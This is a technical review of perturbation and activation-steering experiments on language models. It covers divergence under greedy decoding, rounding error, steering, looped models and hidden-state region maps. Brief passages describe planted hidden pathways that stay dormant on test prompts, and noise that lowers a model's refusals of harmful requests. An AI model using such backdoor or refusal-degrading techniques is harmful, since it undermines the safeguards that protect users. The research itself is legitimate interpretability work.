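The text diverges suddenly because greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token. If the two best tokens score 10.00 and 9.90, a perturbation that narrows the gap by 0.05 does not change the chosen token. If they score 10.00 and 9.98, the same perturbation does. The two runs therefore produce identical text until the perturbation changes the scores enough to put a different token first.

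Two runs can split even if the hidden difference between them doesn't grow. Suppose it stays the same size, and for one token in 500 the choice is close enough that the difference changes which token is chosen. The chance that the runs still agree after 2,000 tokens is (1 − 1/500)^2000, or about 2%, so nearly all pairs would split without any layer amplifying the difference. Jaca and colleagues attribute the split to a perturbation that attention amplifies until it crosses a threshold, but identical text followed by a jump fits both explanations.

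They next limited attention to the most recent w tokens, using a perturbation of 10⁻⁴:

| Attention window | Result |
|---|---|
| One token | The runs never split |
| Very small | They split almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never split |
| Large | They split, but later |

With an attention window of one token, each token attends only to itself, so the perturbation can't spread. With a very small window, the few tokens the model can attend to when it starts its answer are all perturbed. At intermediate sizes, the runs generate enough identical tokens to fill the window before they diverge, which pushes the perturbed prompt out of it.

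With an attention window of w tokens, the prompt's influence should last longer than the window, because each layer can pass information another w − 1 tokens forward. With a window of 16 in each of the model's 28 layers, the prompt can affect at most the next 420 tokens. Two runs that have generated the same tokens up to that point have identical states and can't diverge later. The experiment confirms that attention carries the perturbation forward, which it must, because no other component moves information between tokens. It is weaker evidence that attention makes the perturbation grow.

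### Is this chaos?

In the technical sense, a chaotic system stays within bounds and never settles into a cycle, while tiny differences between nearby states grow exponentially on average. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distance between runs, but the fits were generally poor because the distance grew in jumps. They suggest counting the tokens before the runs first split instead, and acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of exponential growth.

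Because tokens are discrete, a small enough perturbation changes none of the tokens in a finite answer, assuming exact arithmetic and no exact ties. The text therefore has no exponential response to an arbitrarily small perturbation. The hidden states could still have one, but the measured distances grew mainly after the texts had diverged.

The perturbations were also close in size to the computer's rounding error. Jaca and colleagues write that a perturbation must exceed the rounding floor of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the activations, but the two sizes they list for their experiments are 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because embeddings and later activations have different scales, but rounding may still have determined much of what the later layers received.

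Rounding can make a model look far more sensitive than it is. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B in extremely small steps. Most steps had no effect on the final state, but a few made it jump. A jump of 10⁻⁴ after a step of 10⁻¹⁰ looks like a millionfold amplification, even though the jump is tiny. In one test, a single measurement gave an amplification above 900, although the largest singular value of the Jacobian was 615. Averaging 100 measurements with a little added noise brought the estimate down to about 600.

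Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gives a rule of thumb for the same error in Lyapunov exponents. Suppose rounding adds noise of relative size σ to two nearby runs, and the experimenter resets their distance to ε after every step. The measured exponent is then roughly

max( λ, ln(√2 · σ/ε) )

where λ is the true exponent. With σ = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the second term is 2.65, so even runs that really converge would appear to move apart 14-fold at every step. Repeating the measurement with a larger ε exposes the error, because a real exponent doesn't depend on ε.

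Rounding differences alone can make unperturbed runs diverge. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in two 16-bit number formats, and the greedy outputs differed between the formats on 49–100% of prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems under different computing configurations. Over 90% of the examples diverged in the 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

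The second result is hard to reconcile with steady exponential growth. FP32 has 65,536 times finer spacing than BF16. If hidden differences started that much smaller but grew by 10% per token, the split would come only about 116 tokens later, and most long answers would still diverge. A rate of 2.2% fits better with differences that stay small and rarely coincide with a choice between tokens close enough for them to change. This model is a larger relative of the one Jaca and colleagues used, so the comparison is only indirect. Their generation experiments are good evidence of sensitivity to tiny changes, but not of chaos in the technical sense.

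Language models can be chaotic in this sense if researchers change what the model reads back. Jones kept the prompt fixed and, instead of a chosen token, fed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. When a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative of one step of this loop is

DF = (1/T) · Σ_p · J

J is the Jacobian from the input embedding to the final normalised state, T is the temperature, and Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities. The covariance is large when several tokens with very different embeddings have substantial probability. Jones found positive exponents, measured over finite runs, in models with up to 72 billion parameters. In long runs without steering, chaos appeared over a range of intermediate temperatures.

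As the temperature approaches zero, one token usually has nearly all the probability. The covariance then vanishes, and the loop stops feeding back small differences. Greedy decoding also removes small differences from the next input whenever the runs pick the same token. In ordinary generation, however, the growing cache preserves these differences, which is one reason Jones treats ordinary generation as a different system.

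### Steering at every step

The effects of a repeated perturbation can accumulate. *VERS* (2026) describes a method for reducing expressions of doubt that adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. Each altered state stays in the cache, so later tokens attend to more and more of them. The steering removed 99–100% of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. Repetition fell over the course of the answer, so there was no sign of the breakdown that accumulation might have caused. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, had little effect.

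Constant steering isn't always this harmless. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), steering throughout the response cut one reasoning model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 67.6% to 25.6%. Three other models lost at most 1.9 percentage points, but the experimenters had steered them at a third of the strength or less.

The experiment on repetitive text in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* used the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote up to 300 tokens per run. To find a direction associated with repetition, the experimenters subtracted the average hidden state of the least repetitive quarter of runs from that of the most repetitive quarter. A state's position along this direction is called its hidden coordinate. Across 140 separate runs, the average hidden coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the share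 of repeated four-word sequences. The correlation was still 0.565 after the experimenters removed differences between temperatures.

In one experiment, the hidden state was pushed at every step after the first 16 tokens, either in a direction towards repetition or in one of four directions at right angles to it. Runs with a push of zero strength reproduced the original text exactly. At temperature 1, the strongest push towards repetition raised the share of repeated sequences by 25.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 43.3).

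Across the 36 conditions, the change in repetition correlated much more strongly with the later change in the coordinate (0.842) than with the immediate change (0.199). The experimenters measured the later change just before each new push, so it reflects the effects of earlier pushes. They conclude that the coordinate organises how the system evolves.

The design partly explains the gap between the two correlations. A push at right angles to the direction should barely move the coordinate at first, whatever it eventually does to the text, so the immediate change can't distinguish between these conditions.

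Repetition could also cause the later change, rather than result from it. The experimenters defined the coordinate by contrasting repetitive and varied runs, so an unperturbed model that reads repetitive text would probably score high on it too. Running the steered text through the unsteered model would test this. Without that test, the result is good evidence that immediate displacement predicts behaviour poorly, but weak evidence that a lasting internal change produces the behaviour.

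### Recovering in words while the steering continues

A model steered off topic sometimes returns to the question while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Llama and Gemma models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked for simple explanations, such as how to organise a closet, and added a sparse-autoencoder direction for an unrelated topic at every generated token. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each answer into separate attempts wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt for relevance out of 100. The researchers set the strength for each direction so that first attempts would score about 30.

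With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all answers. This rate of successful recovery was below 1% in the other four models. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since directions derived from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B.

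Size may not explain why this model recovered more often. McKenzie and colleagues steered it at a layer about 41% of the way through the network, compared with 48–62% in the other models, partly because this layer produced clearer recoveries. More layers therefore remained to respond to the perturbation. The steering strength also had to fall within a narrow range, because stronger steering led to repetitive text and fewer recoveries.

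To look for components that contribute to the restarts, they then chose 26 autoencoder directions whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with the right or wrong question. Removing all 26 lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% after removing random directions with similar activity. This is reasonable evidence that the set contributes, although most recoveries still happened after it was removed.

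The follow-up on 20 new questions adds little evidence. McKenzie and colleagues report reductions of 30–45%, but with all 26 directions removed, the recovery rate fell only from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from 12 recoveries to 9, with about 240 answers per condition.

In another control, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model needs to detect the steering internally. They gave the same model, without steering, the openings of off-topic answers and let it continue. This setup pairs a clean cache with changed text, as in the example about cats and dogs.

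| | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, given an off-topic opening | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |

Off-topic text in the context is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic self-corrections made it restart more often but did not change the share of restarts that improved the answer.

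After the model restarts, its own corrected text may help keep it on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by comparing three kinds of steered text. On average, continuations scored 8.7 with no relevant text before them, 30.4 after a relevant opening from an unsteered run, and 54.5 when they were the text that originally followed the model's corrections. The researchers conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement, and that something else must explain the rest.

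That conclusion may give too much weight to the unexplained half. All 447 episodes were successful recoveries, so the experimenters had in effect selected the original continuations, but not the new ones, for a good outcome. Some of the remaining difference could come from this selection rather than from resistance inside the model.

These scores don't measure whether the hidden state recovered, and there are signs that it did not. One answer about probability began with human body positions, included the words "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then returned to probability. The second attempt scored 75 instead of 0, but it irrelevantly mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends. Across 146 recoveries, the 26 directions were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that needed no correction, and still 2.1 times as active after the model returned to the question.

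The steering vector also displaced the state at layer 33 for every new token. Later layers may have cancelled some of that displacement, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't compare the steered states with those from an unsteered run on the same text.

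## Changes in the distribution of internal states

After token branching, the distance between two runs' hidden states partly reflects their different words. Researchers can avoid this problem by pooling states from many perturbed runs and comparing them with states pooled from many clean runs. They then check whether the perturbed runs visit the same kinds of state as the clean ones, and how often and in what order they do so.

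### Grouping states into regions

The first step is to divide the space of hidden states into a few regions. The usual method, K-means, chooses K centres that minimise the average squared distance from each state to its nearest centre. Each state belongs to the region of its nearest centre.

Researchers should fit the centres on unperturbed runs and then freeze them. Refitting the centres on the perturbed runs moves the regions to wherever the new states are, which can hide a large shift. Researchers also have to freeze any earlier step that rescales the states or reduces their dimensions.

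The simplest measure is occupancy, the share of states in each region. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two occupancy distributions P and Q through their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no region in common. Suppose clean runs spend 50%, 30% and 20% of their tokens in three regions. If a perturbation changes this to 48%, 31% and 21%, the divergence is about 0.0003 bits. If it changes to 20%, 30% and 50%, M is 35%, 30% and 35%, and both KL terms equal

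0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.257 − 0.161 = 0.096

so the divergence is 0.096 bits.

Chance alone produces some divergence. Two samples of 1,000 independent states from the same three-region distribution differ by about 0.0007 bits on average, so a value of 0.0003 is no evidence of a change. The chance level is higher in practice because neighbouring tokens often have similar states, so they aren't independent samples. Comparing two sets of clean runs gives a more realistic baseline.

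K-means also assigns every state to the region with the nearest centre, however far away that centre is. If the centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, a perturbed state at 500 is counted in the second region. Occupancy can therefore look normal even when the states are far off-distribution. Reporting each state's distance from its nearest centre would reveal this.

### The order of visits

Equal occupancy can hide a different order. Consider two runs through regions A and B:

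A A A A B B B B

A B A B A B A B

Both runs spend half their time in each region, so the divergence between their occupancies is zero. The difference appears in the transition matrix, which gives the share of moves from region i that lead to region j:

T_ij = (moves from i to j) / (all moves from i)

Staying in the same region counts as a move here. In the first run, A follows A in three of four cases, while in the second, B always follows A. Dwell time, the number of consecutive tokens in one region, is four in the first run and one in the second. If a run stays in a region with probability p at every step, its mean dwell time there is 1/(1 − p), or ten tokens for p = 0.9.

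To test whether the order is more than chance, researchers can shuffle the region labels within each run. This keeps the occupancy the same but destroys the order.

Regular transitions between regions do not guarantee orderly computation. A model that repeats one word forever may stay in one region, so its transitions are predictable even though its output has broken down. A change of region can therefore count as reorganisation only if the output is still coherent.

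Researchers have built such maps for language models. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) estimates transition matrices for written reasoning and finds that some regions occur mostly at the start of the reasoning and others at the end. *ReGA* (2025) uses a similar map in a safeguard for language models.

### Whether the regions mean anything

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested region maps on a task where the true transition probabilities are known. X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process that moves between four hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits one of six symbols at each step. X then fitted four regions to the transformers' activations, froze the regions, and estimated the transition matrix on new sequences. The table gives the average KL divergence between the true and estimated transition probabilities; lower is better.

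| How clearly the symbols reveal the process's state | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols clearly revealed the state, an untrained model gave a map nearly as good as a trained model's. The regions therefore largely reflected the visible input rather than anything the model had learned. In a language model, too, a shift in occupancy may show only that the perturbed runs contain different words. When the symbols barely revealed the state, the map was no better than chance, even though the process still had four states and the trained models predicted it almost optimally.

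X also tested whether the regions matter to the output by replacing an activation with one from another sequence. In the clearest condition, the output changed by a KL divergence of 0.236 if the replacement came from a different region and by 0.009 if it came from the same region. In the least clear condition, the figures were 0.003 and 0.001. Researchers need a test like this before they treat a change of region as a change in what the model computes.

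Regions in full-size language models can be hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses K-means to divide agents' hidden states into 12 regions and compares these with labels for what each sentence is doing. The normalised mutual information between regions and labels was 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Another method, which looks for dense groups of states, left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. This suggests that K-means often divides a continuous spread of states into arbitrary pieces, whose borders need not match the plateau boundaries at which later layers change their response. Some regions also became more common when the agent's preferred action became either better or worse, so a shift in occupancy can't show whether a perturbation did harm.

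In a small probe of TinyLlama posted in reply to *Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama*, the regions mostly corresponded to output confidence and how far the state moved between tokens. They had almost no relation to regions fitted to the hidden vectors alone.

### Noise in models that reuse their layers

The looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* follow two designs. In a carry loop, used by Ouro and LoopUS, the prompt enters once and then exists only in the state that the model passes round the loop:

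h_{t+1} = f(h_t)

In a re-read loop, used by Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae, the loop starts from random numbers, and the model supplies the embedded prompt e again on every pass:

h_{t+1} = f(h_t, e)

The experimenters added random noise to the state entering the loop, where α is the ratio of the noise's length to the state's. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the state, so α = 1 turns the state by about 45° and α = 4 by about 76°.

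They then measured the average distance between the noisy and clean runs after each pass. For a set of harmful requests, the table gives the distance after the last pass divided by the distance after the first. The noise levels differ between models.

| Model | Design | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| LoopUS | Carry | 9–10 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Carry | 1.05–1.09 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Carry | 0.96–1.02 |
| Parcae | Re-read | 0.97–0.98 |
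| Huginn | Re-read | 0.93–0.97 |
| Rec-OLMo | Re-read | 0.71–0.91 |

The paper concludes that carry loops amplify perturbations and re-read loops shrink them. The results mostly go in those directions, but the difference was less than 10% in four of the six models, and only LoopUS showed strong amplification. The averages also include tokens after the noisy and clean answers had diverged, so part of each distance comes from the difference in text.

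The answers differed more clearly between the two designs. At α = 4, every carry model produced mostly broken or unrelated text, while the re-read models produced broken text about as often as without noise, even at α = 50. The comparison is uneven, however, because the noise damages the only copy of the prompt in a carry loop but leaves the prompt intact in a re-read loop. A re-read loop also starts from random numbers, and its training rewards reaching the answer from any start. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of the starting point fades in re-read loops, but not that they would absorb damage to information they need. Adding noise to e would test that more directly.

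The paper's main text also describes adding noise only at the last prompt position, but its formula adds noise at every prompt position. The results fit the formula better, because if the noise affected only one position, the model could still get information from the rest of the prompt through attention.

### The dose at which carry loops change

At a small dose (α = 0.25), the averages for attention, confidence and state geometry were almost the same as in clean runs. In the Ouro models, the noisy and clean runs agreed on the first token for 92–98% of prompts, but after 100 tokens they agreed for only 26–48%. The noisy runs resembled ordinary runs that gave different answers, so a comparison of distributions would show no change even though the individual runs had not returned to their original course.

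The next table shows how larger doses affected Ouro-1.4B's answers to prompts that test safety. The last column is the remainder after the other two columns.

| α | Broken text | Fluent and on topic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 75% | 23% |
| 1 | 3% | 82% | 15% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 4 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| 12 | 66% | 1% | 33% |

Several measures of Ouro's internal states changed between α = 1 and α = 2. At α = 2, each new token's attention to itself fell to 84% of its normal level in Ouro-1.4B. The share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the states vary most, rose from 11% to 16%. The paper calls this change a bifurcation, but the experimenters tested no doses between 1 and 2, so it could be gradual.

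The dose α = 2 is the best candidate for reorganisation, because much of the text was still fluent but the models behaved differently. Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of the safety requests instead of 73%. Of the 73 answers the experimenters read in which a refusal had disappeared, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it. In the versions of Ouro trained to reason before answering, the share of answers that opened with reasoning fell from 98–100% to 10–36%, and refusals became more common.

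However, the noise corrupts the prompt, so these changes may only reflect the model processing a garbled request in the normal way. If clean runs on misspelled or scrambled prompts produced the same internal pattern, reorganisation would not be needed to explain the changes.

At α = 4 and above, most of the output met the definition of breakdown, but the internal states still had structure. In the Ouro models, the first principal component accounted for 21–41% of the variance, up from 9–11%. The average probability of the top token rose from 0.79–0.82 to 0.88–0.94, so monitoring for low confidence would not detect the failure.

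The concentration of states on fewer directions may result from the broken text. If a model keeps repeating a few tokens, it will keep producing similar states. The paper suggests this connection for LoopUS, where the main direction's share of the variation rose from 4–6% to 29–45% at α between 8 and 12. A higher share doesn't mean that the states vary less overall, because variation along the main direction may have increased.

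Some answers at these doses were fluent but unrelated to the prompt, an effect the paper calls "prompt amnesia". Those runs might have settled into an orderly pattern while the others broke down. The published statistics average over both kinds of answer, so they can't show whether this happened.

In LoopUS, the output failed before the measured internal pattern changed much. At α = 2 and α = 4, between 71% and 89% of its answers were already broken, but its states kept their normal length and still settled over successive passes. The states changed more between α = 4 and α = 8, when the final states became four to seven times as long as normal. Nearly normal internal averages are therefore not enough to show that a model has absorbed a perturbation.

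### Immediate switching and persistent escape

A perturbed run can enter a new region and leave it a few steps later. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measures temporary and lasting changes separately. Its experiments inject text rather than vectors and group output text rather than hidden states, so the results don't describe the model's internal response. Researchers could apply the same measures to regions of hidden states.

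Kaplanski had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted a passage partway through, taken from another run of the same kind. A separate embedding model turned the most recent 4,000 characters of context into a vector at each step, and K-means sorted these vectors into 12 clusters. A run that starts in cluster A can then do several things:

| Before the injection | Just after | At the end | Outcome |
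|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Temporary jump |
| A | B | B | Persistent escape, same new cluster |
| A | B | C | Persistent escape, another cluster |
| A | A | C | Later drift |

The simplest measure, raw switching, leaves out this history and counts only how often a run ended in a different cluster from a control run with no injection. Half the runs switched with an injection of about 40 tokens, and the rate levelled off near 67% as injections got longer. But random sampling alone made two control runs end in different clusters about 35% of the time, so the injection added at most about 32 percentage points.

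Persistent escape was rarer when the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters of context. About 16% of runs jumped to a new cluster and ended in it, and about 36% jumped and ended anywhere outside the original cluster at the largest dose of 400 tokens. When the loop kept the full history, the share that jumped and ended outside the original cluster reached 50% near 400 tokens and 75–80% by 1,500 tokens. So whether the effect lasted depended heavily on whether the injected text stayed in the context.

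The immediate jump is less informative at high doses because the clusters describe text that includes the injection. A 1,500-token passage is about 6,000 characters long, so it fills the 4,000-character window. As expected, about 96% of runs jumped at these doses.

This also makes it harder to tell whether a run stayed in its new cluster. With the full history, the share of runs that ended in the cluster they first jumped to was 51% at 1,500 tokens but 32% at 2,000. Kaplanski attributes about half of this drop to the injected text dominating the first measurement. After another 50 steps, with the clusters frozen, the shares were 53% and 46%.

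An experimenter can also cause a switch by overwriting the old state. Nearly every run switched when the injected passage replaced the whole context, but only 12–32% did when the model read the passage once and the loop kept the model's own output as the next context. Similarly, when an experiment replaces a hidden state outright, an immediate change of region may result from the replacement itself.

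The injected passages came from other runs of the same loop, so the model probably also reaches the new clusters without intervention. This looks more like reorganisation than breakdown, though the evidence is limited to the text.

### Damage to heads and weights

Damage to a model's weights perturbs the hidden states at every token. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, damaged the last four of GPT-2-medium's 24 layers by either removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each layer or adding noise to the weights. The model then generated 256 tokens in each of 15 trials per condition.

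They summarised each trial with an index, Ψ′, that averages two standardised measures: how long correlations last from token to token, and how much the synchrony between recorded channels varies over time. In the table, the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the trials.

| Condition | Mean Ψ′ | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, reasoning prompts | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.19 | 0.41 |
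| Heads removed | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Intact, very high temperature | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| Intact, told to repeat a word or phrase | −0.58 | 0.51 |

The damaged models scored lower than the intact one on average, but the distributions overlapped and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.113 for removed heads and 0.125 for weight noise). Ugail and Howard interpret the overlap as a sign of continuous variation rather than a switch between distinct states.

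The data don't rule out a switch, in which some damaged runs collapse and the rest stay normal. If a third of the damaged runs had collapsed, the distributions would still overlap and the damaged trials would be more spread out, which matches the results. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence, because reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 45 trials per condition. However, the damaged models scored well above the intact model on repetition prompts, so there is no sign that most runs collapsed into repetition.

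A bigger problem is that Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded activations from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, which the damage could affect only by changing the emitted tokens. Ψ′ therefore reflects how undamaged layers respond to different text and can't show whether the damaged layers reorganised or broke down. To test that, researchers would have to record from the damaged layers while giving both models the same text.

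## What perturbation experiments can and cannot establish

When a perturbation fades over later layers, the model's internal organisation may be robust, but that conclusion rests on several assumptions. The perturbed state has to resemble states that the model reaches on real text, and later layers have to handle it with the mechanisms they use on text. The response has to depend on what the researcher changed, not just on how large the change was. Other perturbations have to fade too, including ones chosen to do damage. Returning to the original course also has to be the right response.

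### States that no text produces

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length can read only finitely many prompts, so its natural hidden states are isolated points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state. Even if a researcher builds the steering vector so that one token's state matches, the next token's state almost surely doesn't. The theorem concerns only exact matches and applies equally to a displacement of a billionth of the state's length, so it can't show whether an experiment's states are unnatural enough to matter.

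Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far common intervention methods move hidden states. They tested mean-difference vectors, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns the directions that carry a variable and swaps the components along them between two runs. All three methods produced states that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differ from each other.

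Swapping parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations exist for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

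An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that have no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a toy network with three neurons, natural states of class A activate the first or second neuron and never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B state flips the answer to A, but only by activating the third neuron. The experimenter sees the expected answer and wrongly attributes it to the neurons that natural class-A states activate.

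Grant and colleagues suggest projecting such states back onto the region between natural states, which removes the flip. But their example has two class-B states, and the same vector flips the other one through the first neuron, which class A does use. Projection removes that flip too, because both states land on the midpoint between the two natural class-A states, where the network's score is exactly zero. Projection can therefore also lead researchers to reject an intervention that worked through an ordinary route.

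A perturbation can also be dormant, meaning it has no effect in one context but a large effect in another. In an extended version of the toy network, the altered state gives class A when a context value is 0.7 and an unrelated third class when the value is 0.8. No natural state would give that third class at 0.8. An unchanged output on the tested prompts is therefore weak evidence of absorption.

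### Looking natural is not enough

Several methods keep altered states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty for distance from the average natural state with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, small penalties reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on hidden states and uses it to keep steered states natural.

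*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers hidden states along the curved surface on which natural states lie. Steering from Monday to Thursday along this surface moves probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line instead passes through the interior, and probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours. A sudden jump in a dose curve may therefore come partly from the path the experimenter chose.

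A perturbed hidden state's distance from natural states is a poor indicator of whether an intervention depends on a pathway that is normally inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways activate only when some measurement of the hidden state exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so the models behave normally on those prompts. Switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them.

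When a model had to choose between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway usually produced states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting the planted-pathway successes, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small, typical-looking shifts change the model's choice, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

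Their own test keeps every MLP neuron in later layers, at the final token, within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when the pathway used 128 neurons that each stayed in range and were unusual only in combination. Adding a projection onto nearby natural activations raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but Qwen2.5-7B remained near chance on the pronoun task.

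In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that hidden pathways through such neurons are rare, but it doesn't rule out pathways that depend on unusual combinations. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations.

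Researchers could test recovery in the same way, by holding later neurons within their natural range. If those neurons cancel a perturbation only by leaving that range, the recovery should disappear. The original result would then be weak evidence of how the model corrects errors on real text.

### Writing a state that the model uses

An intervention can also change the answer without changing the information the model computes it from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguished this from a change in the information itself by using a task in which every edit has a known consequence. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. The state includes one bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model must track it.

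The experimenters changed the hidden state at the token for this bit, at layer 12, so that it represented the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. Suppose the written token is 1 and the next move flips the bit. The model should then write 0 if it computes from the text, or 1 if it computes from the edited state.

In two versions of the task with different rules, the model followed the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. The 2% is a weak baseline because the random edits matched the real one in rank (the number of dimensions they could use) but not in length. Projecting the same difference onto 16 random dimensions out of 3,584 would keep only about 7% of its length.

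Two other controls are more convincing. When the experimenters kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. They also copied in a real state from another run in which a different bit had come next. In 80% and 90% of cases, the model applied the current move to the copied state rather than repeating what had followed in the other run. A general disturbance can't easily explain why the answers depend correctly on the next move. Models trained only on final answers, or not trained on the task at all, stayed at chance.

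In those tests, the experimenters supplied the correct text up to the edit. They also ran tests in which the model wrote its own text, and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited token. In these runs, the next bit followed the edit in 66% and 90% of cases, and the final answer followed it in 72% and 85%. Once the model has written a changed bit, it can compute later states from the text, so the final answers don't show that the edit itself persisted.

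Ordinary steering failed comparable tests. Shih and colleagues studied function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads while a model performs a task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B prompts containing ten worked examples with shuffled answers, then tried to restore performance on the task by changing the last token's state at one layer. The table gives the gain in the right answer's score as a percentage of the gain from copying in states from the correct prompt at every remaining layer.

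| Change at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Another task's vector, same length | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random vector, same length | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The natural length is the distance between the states for the correct and shuffled prompts, typically 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times that length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering therefore worked without recreating the state the model reaches when it performs the task normally, and in Qwen it didn't depend on choosing the right task.

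The effect also depended on the vector staying in the residual stream. When the experimenters subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, the task-specific effect vanished. Much of the effect remained only if they waited until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, so the model had not quickly converted the vector into a task state of its own. This held for all fourteen vectors tested this way, which came from four tasks. The comparison in the table covers only one task and one layer per model, which the experimenters chose because steering worked well there.

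### Disturbances of equal size

Any sufficiently large disturbance might have the same effect as the intended one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by turning the copied hidden states in random directions without changing their length. The test used about 65,000 copies, from 100 mathematics problems, that had led to the right answer.

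| Angle from the copied state | 0° | 41° | 60° | 76° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still led to the right answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The steady decline is good evidence that the content of the state matters. The paper also concludes that disturbance alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect, but this is less certain. The experimenters left out copies that had originally failed because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance, but a control should count those successes.

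Depending on the layer, 18–33% of all copies in Llama led to the right answer. If random vectors succeeded in 20.7% of all attempts, the copied content would add little. The overall rate for random vectors is probably lower, because the selected copies come disproportionately from easier problems, but measuring how much lower would require a test on all copies.

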